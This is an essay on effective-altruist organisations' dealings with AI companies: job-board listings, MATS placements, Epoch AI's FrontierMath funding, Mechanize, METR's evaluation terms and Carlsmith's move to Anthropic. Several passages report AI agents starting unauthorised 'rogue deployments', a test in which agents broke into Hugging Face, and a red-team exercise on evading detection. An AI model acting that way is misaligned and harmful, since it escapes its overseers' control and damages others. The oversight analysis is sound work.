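The job board doesn't rely on this argument. Conor Barnes, who runs it, later told another critic that he wouldn't list a job he thought was harmful just because a reader might do less harm in it than someone else. He thought that was too much to ask of a stranger.

### Raymond Arnold's call to remove OpenAI

In the summer of 2024 the 80,000 Hours job board was still listing jobs at OpenAI. Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, objected on 3 July in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), which he posted as Raemon. He argued that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that effective altruist organisations shouldn't give it free help with hiring. He singled out 80,000 Hours because he thought its board was the largest channel through which effective altruists found jobs. He also had doubts about listing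 Anthropic, but thought that case was less clear.

Arnold's evidence included the secret non-disparagement agreements and OpenAI's broken promise of computing power to its superalignment team. He also cited Helen Toner, a former board member, who said that Sam Altman had misled the board, for instance by giving it false information about the company's safety processes. She also said the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Several former employees had told Arnold or the public that OpenAI didn't seem on course to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly.

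Arnold didn't think that everyone should refuse to work at OpenAI. Some people might do good there if they had a clear plan and could keep their own judgement under social pressure. But he thought this so difficult that it was worth discussing only for about one effective altruist in 200, and he expected such people to hear about jobs through friends. A job board, by contrast, sends people who know little about the company. He accepted that the case for listing security jobs was plausible, but he would have dropped those too, because he thought OpenAI had exploited effective altruists and should find its own security staff.

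His proposal left room for OpenAI to return to good standing, though he found it hard to say how. He would give little weight to an apology from Altman. A new safety team wouldn't convince him either, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. He wanted actions that a company that was only pretending would be unwilling to take. Altman's departure would have made him reconsider. He would also have reconsidered, to a lesser extent, if senior leaders had admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman to account, and said what evidence would change their plans for building larger models.

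Asking for actions that require sacrifice is sensible after a broken promise, but these were so unlikely, as Arnold acknowledged about Altman leaving, that OpenAI had little reason to attempt them for the sake of a job board. Arnold agreed with a commenter that the communities had no real bargaining power over the company. He cared more about how the listings affected the communities' own understanding of OpenAI, and removing them could improve that understanding even if the company never noticed.

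Arnold was particularly worried about safety-washing. A person who takes a product job labelled "alignment" contributes little to safety. Arnold thought such a person would also learn a distorted idea of what alignment research is and become a worse researcher.

### Barnes's reply and how to recognise a safety job

Conor Barnes replied in less than two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he didn't consider a listing on the job board an endorsement of the organisation. The job board listed roles in which people could work on important problems or gain the skills to do so, sometimes at organisations whose mission he disagreed with.

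About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and work directly on safety. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI were certainly reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. He also thought safety research there was valuable even if the researchers had little power in the company.

This was a bigger change of policy than his reply suggested. In February 2024 his colleague Benjamin Hilton had written that AI companies could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and had called that the core reason for listing such jobs. The critic Remmelt Ellen, who quoted this, had been complaining to 80,000 Hours since May 2023, first by email and then in public. He said the staff responded each time by removing a single listing and otherwise pointing him to their articles. Arnold had published without warning anyone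 because he found such private discussions paralysing, and Ellen's experience suggests his concern was reasonable.

Arnold stopped arguing about the security jobs and asked how Barnes would know if a safety job were fake. His example was a current advertisement for an alignment researcher. The job involved running machine learning experiments, writing code to manage human data, and extending what the best language models could do. Arnold guessed, with 60% confidence, that it was really a capabilities job and was alignment work in name only.

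Barnes said he already left out some OpenAI roles because he doubted they were focused on safety. He judged roles largely by team. He was excited about the Alignment Science team, which said it was working on keeping AI systems under control as they become too capable for people to supervise directly. He also supported the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks. He was less sure about the Safety Systems team, where safety work might blend into product work. He would consider dropping a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, if it changed its stated goal to something less concerned with safety, or if its research didn't match its description.

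Barnes usefully named evidence that would change his mind, but his tests are weak. The superalignment team had an admirable stated goal and published research during its short existence, so it would have passed even while OpenAI was withholding the computing power it had promised the team. RLHF research would also have passed, and people still disagree about whether it contributed more to safety or to ChatGPT. A better test would include what a company gives a team, such as computing power and a say over when models are released. Outsiders seldom know this, but former team members do, and by July 2024 many of them were free to talk.

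Barnes said he didn't expect the teams' descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Arnold replied that Barnes was trusting OpenAI's word too much after the company had broken clear commitments, and that a description can be sincere and still misleading. A team may believe that experiments on today's models will teach it how to control much more capable ones, but be wrong about how much it is learning.

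### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter on Arnold's post, thought many readers would see any listing as partial approval, because 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good. He suggested splitting the board into a section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for all other jobs that might be valuable. He said he would think better of the existing board if a survey found that fewer than 10% of its users took it as endorsing the organisations. Jeff Kaufman, who saw the board as endorsing roles, said he would support a similar split if many users turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers.

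Oliver Habryka preferred one list with blunt warnings. Effective altruists had vouched for FTX's founder, and Habryka thought 80,000 Hours had become something like a rating agency, which must be able to give bad ratings. He drafted a warning that compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does. Cotton-Barratt kept the comparison in his own version but made it more tentative, because he was less sure that OpenAI was doing harm and feared that harsh public language turns small quarrels into large ones.

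A commenter called Elizabeth asked what the listing achieved. OpenAI is the most famous AI company, so anyone able to do important safety work there has already heard of it. She argued that a listing mainly affects undecided people, and reassures them by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approves. She thought disclaimers might make this worse, since readers would wonder how good a job must be for 80,000 Hours to list it at such a dangerous company. Kaufman conceded that he knew of nobody whose plans the listing would improve, though he didn't think it did much harm.

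Elizabeth's argument is the best one for delisting OpenAI's safety research jobs, because it holds even if the jobs are good. She made an exception for security. A specialist in protecting computer systems from theft may never have thought of applying to an AI company, and a listing could give them the idea. The argument is also weaker for lesser-known companies.

80,000 Hours kept listing jobs at OpenAI but revised the note about them. By 8 August, the note said that 80,000 Hours "posts" specific opportunities there, instead of "recommends" them, and "considerations" had become "concerns about doing harm". The note also mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff, linking to a news story about agreements that stopped people from talking to regulators. Nanda thought it should have linked to a report on OpenAI's threats to take back equity, which he would want to warn a friend about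 first. Arnold called the new text an improvement. However, readers who skim job listings may not notice the changed verb, and the survey Cotton-Barratt wanted would have better shown how readers interpret the listings.

### The job board in 2026

The 80,000 Hours job board still lists OpenAI. On 11 November 2026, it showed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all marked "AI safety, policy & security roles only". No other employer had more than 17. The board's employer directory described all three companies in the same words, as AI research and product companies with teams working on alignment, policy and security.

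The label addresses the complaint about capabilities jobs better than the one about safety-washing, because someone still has to decide which jobs get it. Policy jobs are an especially doubtful case. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at the companies often do useful work, but warns of a conflict of interest, since they help write the rules for their own employer.

80,000 Hours' job board has also become much more focused on AI. In July 2026, *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board's manager wrote that recent progress had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and that transformative AI might plausibly arrive within five years. Since an earlier change of focus in 2025, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant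 jobs.

80,000 Hours would keep listing junior jobs in the other fields, largely for their career capital. It hopes that people who take them will later use their skills on AI, and admits that it values the jobs for different reasons than the charities offering them do. The policy includes nothing new about jobs at AI companies. But a five-year timeline weakens the case for taking a capabilities job there as training, because a person who spends three of those years speeding up AI has only two left to make up for it.

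Listing jobs for career capital has confused readers before. One EA Forum user had assumed that every job on the board was there for its direct impact, and ran a Twitter poll after learning otherwise. Of 140 votes, 55% were from people who also hadn't known and thought it important. The user wanted 80,000 Hours to say which jobs were listed for which reason. Its staff replied that this wasn't feasible, because every job offers some impact and some career capital. They explained the policy more clearly on the site, and in September 2023 the user considered the complaint mostly resolved. On 20 August 2026 the user wrote that the board was misleading again, without giving details. The timing suggests that the July policy may have been the reason.

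Barnes thinks the board's layout and FAQ page keep the risk of misunderstanding low. The *Opportunities Board*, another effective altruist site, states a "route to impact" for the jobs it describes, which Barnes's colleagues called infeasible. In June 2026 it labelled a post on OpenAI's Preparedness team, with a salary of $325,000, "Direct high impact on an important cause". An alignment research job at OpenAI had both that label and one for career capital. The labels show that a board can tell readers why it lists a job, even if the two reasons overlap. They also show that Arnold's proposal, which he had addressed to similar organisations too, did not persuade the people who run at least one other site.

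80,000 Hours' newer advice is also for people who already work at AI companies. In a guide published with a 2026 video about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and offers to advise them. It gives the example of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in response. This advice avoids most of the dispute about recruitment because it is about how people use positions they already hold.

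### Where MATS graduates go

Many people reach AI companies through training programmes as well as job boards. The best known is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. Its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and of non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR. In 2026 MATS began running three programmes a year, and its autumn fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Around 2,200 people applied for the summer programme and about 120 got offers, according to MATS' review of its selection process.

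In its call for applications for that summer, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows in four years. It said about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The figures don't show how many of the 80% work for AI companies.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on an earlier survey, answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of those invited. Of those who answered, 78% said they were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, including as independent researchers. Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, though two of them answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three was helping start-ups meant to make AI safer, and the other two worked on pre-training at Anthropic.

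The small number of alumni who reported working on capabilities doesn't settle the worry that MATS trains staff for AI companies' main business. About 85 alumni didn't answer, and those who had moved from safety into capabilities work may have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it.

The dispute over AI companies hiring these graduates is mostly about those who do safety work. By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, a graduate who joins an alignment team at Anthropic may have one of the most useful jobs available. Critics such as Remmelt Ellen and Joe Rogero, who argue against even safety jobs at these companies, would consider that graduate a loss. Non-profits and governments also want to hire these graduates, but 80,000 Hours says governments can't match the companies' pay.

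Mentors from AI companies probably make MATS better, because they know the newest models and can give fellows problems that matter in practice. They also introduce fellows to their own employers. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, mostly the more engaged ones, 24 credited MATS with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. 80,000 Hours values this kind of career capital, and fellows can get it without first spending years on capabilities work.

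Both sides would interpret even complete placement figures differently, because alumni classify their own jobs. One of the two alumni working on pre-training at Anthropic described the work as "Alignment and pretraining" and chose the capabilities category. Another alumnus with the same duties could have chosen alignment and been counted in the 78%.

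## Safety organisations that work with AI companies: Epoch AI, Mechanize and METR

A MATS graduate who joins Anthropic decides only for themselves, but a safety organisation that takes an AI company's money or tests its unreleased models also commits its staff, contractors and donors, who may not know the terms. For example, in the winter of 2024–25, many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch AI learned that OpenAI had paid for their work and could read it.

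### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI is a non-profit that collects data on AI and publishes research on where it is heading. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models). According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The results mean little if a model has already seen the answers, so Epoch AI had its contractors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them into online editors.

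On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Four earlier versions of the paper hadn't mentioned the company. In January a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had expected Epoch to keep the problems private and run every test itself. Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student, said six major contributors hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Two days later, Meyer (2025) covered the reaction for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

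On 19 January, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, apologised in a comment on the LessWrong post. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its mathematicians a condition of the deal. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally.

Epoch AI disclosed the full terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

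The two accounts differ on how much Epoch could have told its contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what OpenAI could see. According to the later post, Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI in public but was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It did tell some of them, and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote that these were the people who had asked. The contract explains why contributors weren't given OpenAI's name, but Epoch could still have told all of them enough to let them refuse the work.

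### What OpenAI gained from access

One reader of the LessWrong post saw no harm, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on and a faked score would not make AI more powerful. Others answered that a good test can speed up research even if nobody trains on it. Developers try many small changes before they build a large model, and if they can run a difficult test as often as they like, they learn which changes help. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself, OpenAI would have learned little more than how well each finished model did.

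An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. One commenter found this plausible for o3, because mathematicians had only started writing the problems around September. The denial is less reassuring about later models. Another commenter accepted that the benchmark might speed up OpenAI's work a little, but thought it more important that the public could see how capable AI was becoming.

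The acceleration was probably small. One outsider estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and OpenAI could easily have paid someone else to make one. But a test that OpenAI had openly commissioned for itself would have impressed fewer people, and some mathematicians might have refused to write questions for it. Epoch's reputation made OpenAI's claim about o3 more credible than it would have been with a benchmark from an ordinary contractor.

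The critics doubted the score for the same reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Besiroglu had described these unseen problems as an extra safeguard, but bruce warned readers on the EA Forum that the set didn't exist yet.

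Even a finished set of 50 problems is a fairly weak check. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 new ones could fall anywhere between about 13% and 37% by chance. A test this size would catch a model that had memorised most of its answers, but not one that had gained a few points because its developers had tuned it on similar problems. OpenAI would also have the text of all 50, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

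Readers told Epoch to get OpenAI's promise about training in writing. One contributor to the benchmark said this wouldn't reassure them much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise. Someone replied that a written contract would at least expose OpenAI to a lawsuit if a whistleblower showed that it had broken the promise. It was reasonable to want a written contract from OpenAI after the secret exit agreements of 2024.

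Epoch changed its terms for later benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla promised that Epoch would own any future benchmarks it developed, give AI companies equal access, tell every contributor who was paying, and name the funders at release. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its own models' FrontierMath results. Epoch was also considering testing models before release, but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

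Epoch kept OpenAI as a client. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two contracts with the company in 2026, one of them to audit FrontierMath's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind. Before accepting a client, Epoch now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Epoch's current rules would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath dispute, but they don't restrict what a company does with a public benchmark. FrontierMath helped only one developer tune its models. A benchmark that helps every developer do so makes comparisons fairer but may speed up AI more.

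### Mechanize and the people who had paid for Epoch

Three months after his apology, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start a company, Mechanize. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that the company would help to automate the whole economy. It would build simulated workplaces in which an AI system uses a computer, carries out long tasks, coordinates with others and copes with interruptions. Software scores the system's work, and reinforcement learning trains it towards higher scores. The founders pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*).

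This is clearly capabilities work. It is also close to what Epoch does, since a simulated office with a scoring program can be used to measure or train an AI system. Nat Friedman, one of the investors, had paid for a pilot of FrontierMath.

Epoch had received about $13 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) by the end of March 2025. It had also raised money and advertised jobs on the EA Forum. People on the forum were angry that money for safety work had paid to train Mechanize's founders, and Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize should have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a protest group, called Besiroglu a "traitor" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

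Barnett, who had also been called a traitor, replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI and spent it on speeding AI up. As far as he knew, the grants that had paid his salary contained nothing about slowing AI. He said Mechanize had its own investors and did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's tools or data. He thought it absurd that a former employee should have to follow past donors' wishes forever. A critic pointed out that "meaningful" was vague. Barnett thought it unfair to keep treating an accusation as credible when nobody had offered evidence for it.

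The better criticisms would apply even if no money had been misused. One commenter argued that a forecasting group needs staff who disagree about AI, because otherwise its forecasts will share one bias. That requires colleagues and outsiders to talk freely with people who think the risk is small. If those people later use what they learn to start an AI company, funders will be tempted to hire only people who share their worries. Another commenter compared Barnett's case to a lawyer who trains at an environmental charity and then takes a well-paid job at a logging firm. Many governments make officials wait before taking certain jobs, partly so that they don't appear to have abused a public post. This commenter didn't think Barnett had broken any accepted rule.

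Barnett had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk while he worked at Epoch, so nobody who followed him could claim to have been deceived. A funder that wants a waiting period can put one in the grant and the employment contracts. The rule would deter some good applicants, and people would still remember what they had learned after a year's wait, but everyone would know about it before they started.

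Some of the anger also came from a misunderstanding about Epoch. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi called it an AI safety organisation, but Sevilla describes it as neutral on whether progress in AI is good. During the dispute he said that he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become less worried as he did. He favoured faster development, partly because he wanted his older relatives to benefit from it. Although he didn't think anyone faced such a choice, he said he would refuse to delay AI by 100 years even if this cut the chance that it turned out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then.

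Many effective altruists count future generations equally, and anyone who does would accept Sevilla's imaginary deal at once. A donor with that view may still want Epoch's data, because they are useful to people who disagree with Sevilla. But one commenter asked whether an organisation whose opinions change should offer to return unspent money. It probably doesn't need to do so for grants that paid for data, as long as the data are still honest and public.

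Coefficient Giving continued to fund Epoch, granting it $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and $22.7 million in October 2026, its largest grant to Epoch so far. Sevilla wrote that it was natural for staff to sometimes leave and start things based on different beliefs. His other example was Marius Hobbhahn, who had left to found Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Sevilla added that if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, Epoch might negotiate a fair price.

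### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders gave their fullest defence in October 2025. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that societies have little choice about which technologies they develop, because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in the same year, on different continents. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephone designs on the same day. The Aztecs, like Europeans, had irrigation, cities laid out in grids and professional armies, although the two had had no contact.

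Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but argue that this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They say nothing can replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Katja Grace had cited human cloning as successful restraint, but they reply that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage. They argue that automation would bring benefits quickly, so countries that refuse it would fall behind. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do so.

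Their distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is a good one and weakens some of Grace's examples. But their case gets less support from nuclear weapons than they suggest, because only nine states have them after eighty years, although more could build them. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, the co-founder of an AI start-up, replies that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, for instance by developing protective ones first.

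More importantly, Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, and most people who want to slow AI are asking for delay. Even if automation will come eventually, that isn't a reason to help it come sooner.

That depends on their second claim, that full automation is desirable. They predict great wealth, cures that could extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely agrees that technology shapes society, objects that they list possibilities here with almost no argument. Their essay doesn't address the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the reason people in the safety communities objected to Mechanize.

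The two claims also weaken each other. If others would automate the economy just as soon, Mechanize deserves little blame for the dangers, but also little credit for the cures it hopes to hasten. If Mechanize does bring automation forward by several years, it brings the dangers forward by the same amount.

### How METR deals with the companies it tests

METR, the non-profit where Beth Barnes works, depends on AI companies even more than Epoch does, because it tests their models, sometimes before release. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems, but it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. It states on its website whether each evaluation was a partnership or involved no company.

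METR also tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This closes an obvious way around the ban on payment. The rule doesn't mention investors. Epoch took $600,000 in January 2025 from an investor, Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round.

Refusing money removes one reason to please a company, but METR still needs the company's permission to see unreleased models. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its pre-release tests as informal pilots and said it didn't yet have formal commitments on access. A company could therefore stop cooperating after an unwelcome report without breaking a promise.

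METR later got better terms from AI companies. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company as a whole, because the danger depends on how a company uses its AI systems internally as well as on any single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first such assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. They let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

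METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could decide which non-public evidence METR might publish, but METR said the companies had no editorial control. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which the agents run without permission, but couldn't yet make these deployments hard to shut down.

So METR could publish bad news under these terms. But a company can still withhold the evidence for a conclusion, and readers then have to trust METR. It would help if METR reported how much evidence each company had refused to release, even when it couldn't describe that evidence.

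METR also has to keep the companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only some METR staff may see. The levels cover METR's relationships with companies and its funding as well as access to models. These restrictions protect companies from leaks and make it easier for rivals to trust the same evaluator, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check a judgement based on the most sensitive material.

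FAR.AI, once a resident of the Lightcone Offices, does take money from AI developers. Under its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, it discloses what share of its revenue comes from consulting for them and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but the policy rules out any agreement that would limit its comments on models already available to the public. This last rule addresses the risk that evaluators will be barred from speaking, which METR's refusal of payment doesn't by itself prevent, since an unpaid evaluator could still have agreed to stay quiet.

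### Investigators after an incident and evaluators inside the company

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, published reports on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR called its report a brief independent investigation. METR's ban on payment applies to risk assessments of this kind, but incident investigators also need the company's records of what the agents did. A company can influence the findings by choosing which records to hand over, even if it doesn't pay for the report or edit it. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking for complete records and publishing a list of what they asked for and didn't get.

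An evaluator who works inside an AI company can ask engineers how a safeguard works in practice and notice systems that nobody thought to mention, so they have less need to guess what to request. As part of METR's assessment in early 2026, a red-teamer (someone who looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker) spent three weeks at Anthropic. The task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

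That September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies embed outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. METR had already tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026.

How useful embedded evaluators are will depend on terms that are easy to leave out of a pledge. Evaluators have an incentive to be agreeable if the company chooses them and can dismiss them. They are freer to challenge the company if an outside body appoints them for a fixed period that the company can't cut short. They also need permission to publish their conclusions, or at least to report them to a regulator, because otherwise they can tell the public less than an outsider can, despite knowing more.

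Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for two years may also come to see things as the staff do, as one of 80,000 Hours' experts feared new employees would, and may hope for a job there afterwards. Replacing evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems. Three weeks is probably short enough to avoid most of this pressure, but too short to see how a company behaves when a safety problem threatens a launch.

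### Evaluators who own shares in an AI company

The people best able to do this work have often worked at the companies. Barnes wrote that AI companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of training. METR therefore needs to hire people who might otherwise work at these companies, and has to compete with the companies on pay. Many former employees also own shares in their old company.

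An evaluator who owns shares in a company has a reason to want a favourable report, and a stronger one if the shares don't trade publicly. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of shares and writes a report that lowers the company's value by 1%. The evaluator loses $10,000. But if the company can exclude critics from the share sales it arranges, as OpenAI once threatened to do, the evaluator may be unable to sell any of the shares for years.

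*Editorial standards and ethics*, published by the AI publication Transformer, bars staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover, or in AI funds, but allows broad index funds. A reporter with a serious conflict of interest, such as a spouse at an AI company, can't report directly on that company. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about conflicts. Epoch, by contrast, invests some of its own money in AI and chip companies so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes very important. This is a sensible way to plan a budget, but it gives an organisation that tests AI models a stake in the companies that make them. A broad index fund would offer some of the same protection with less of a conflict.

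METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in the reports they affect. This is useful because readers don't have to search for the disclosures. But disclosure should be the last resort for an evaluator's own shares, because readers can't tell how much the shares influenced a judgement.

A ban on hiring anyone with shares would exclude many of the people who understand the companies best, some of whom can't sell. A better rule would let an evaluator hire them, require them to sell at the first opportunity, and bar them from assessing their former employer until they do. They shouldn't assess its rivals either, because someone with shares in OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. This would rule them out of reports covering several companies, such as METR's assessment of early 2026. If METR needed their knowledge for such a report, they could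 explain how the companies train their models and leave the conclusions to colleagues who own no shares.

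## Taking a safety job at an AI company: Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith publicly explained why he was about to take a safety job at Anthropic, although he thought AI had at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future. A safety evaluator who owns shares in an AI company can avoid a conflict of interest by leaving the conclusions to a colleague who owns none, but a safety employee cannot avoid it this way because the company pays for all their work.

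Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019. He led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and he wrote long reports on AI systems that seek power. At Anthropic he would help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants its model to have. Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, a later podcast interview, introduces him as working on the constitution.

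### What Carlsmith hoped to achieve

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that the job might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He wasn't confident of this, and saw the job partly as a way to find out. He had written about AI companies from a distance for years and was finishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. He wanted to learn what the essays had missed, and to work with the people most likely to put such ideas into practice.

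Carlsmith raised the main objection to the work himself. A constitution helps only if the AI follows it, and many people who fear an AI takeover expect the AI to disobey. It is easy to write "do not take over the world", but nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable system will comply. Some people add that the wording is hard too, because a system might follow an instruction literally with terrible results, as in the story of King Midas. But they think developers are on course to fail at making the AI obey before the wording matters.

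Carlsmith gave some weight to both arguments but still thought the work worth trying. Some of the danger comes from obedient systems, and a lot of behaviour falls between obedience and open defiance. He thought these ambiguous cases might matter for the risk of a takeover. He expected a constitution's content to affect how well developers can get a model to follow it. The text also matters for other dangers, such as a person trying to use AI to seize power.

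These are reasons to think the work could be useful, but they don't show that it is more useful than his alternatives. He said most of his doubts about the move concerned those alternatives, and he chose not to discuss them. In the EA Forum discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter called calebp wouldn't have been surprised if shaping an AI's personality turned out to be very important, but pointed out that one could say the same about many untried projects. Carlsmith's best reason is probably that the job suits him. He is a philosopher who has spent seven years thinking about what powerful AI systems might want, and few people have that background.

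### Helping a company that he thinks a wiser world would stop

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. An AI company can do some useful things more easily than anyone else, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence that they behave dangerously, setting an example for rivals and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race between AI companies. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

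He mentioned two problems with that comparison. Without Anthropic, its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. And a company that employs so many of the people who worry about AI leaves fewer for governments and non-profits. He accepted that he would add to this concentration. He was also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple the business.

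He is much more pessimistic about the industry as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan available, as he describes it, relies on either alignment turning out to be easy or less capable AI systems solving it quickly, under commercial pressure, and without developers being able to check the work properly. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. The only defence he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else would build it anyway. He would prefer governments and companies to make sure that nobody does until people understand far more about safety.

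Greg Colbourn, an EA Forum commenter, said that this read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He quoted many passages and accused Carlsmith of using convoluted arguments to excuse something he knew was wrong. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply thought the objections were weaker, and the answers to them stronger, than Colbourn did. By the next day, 16 readers had marked that they disagreed with Colbourn and three that they agreed. Another commenter explained that people could reject both Carlsmith's conclusion and the accusation that he was deceiving himself.

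Colbourn made a better point in a later comment. He thought Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith had discussed this kind of work in general terms. He thinks the world needs both restraint and progress on safety, since a pause is meant to buy time for safety research. He also thinks company staff can support restraint. But he didn't compare the constitution job with a specific job working on a treaty, so readers can't judge whether he chose well.

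Carlsmith also argued that he didn't have to settle whether Anthropic does good overall, because his choice depended on the difference he would make by working there. He accepted that, as a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, for better or worse, but a particular employee's work can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company adds 100 units of risk to the world and has 1,000 equally useful employees, so that a typical new employee adds 0.1 units. A safety researcher might also add 0.1 units, by making the company's models more useful and improving its reputation, but remove 0.3 units. That researcher would reduce risk by 0.2 units overall, even though the company is harmful.

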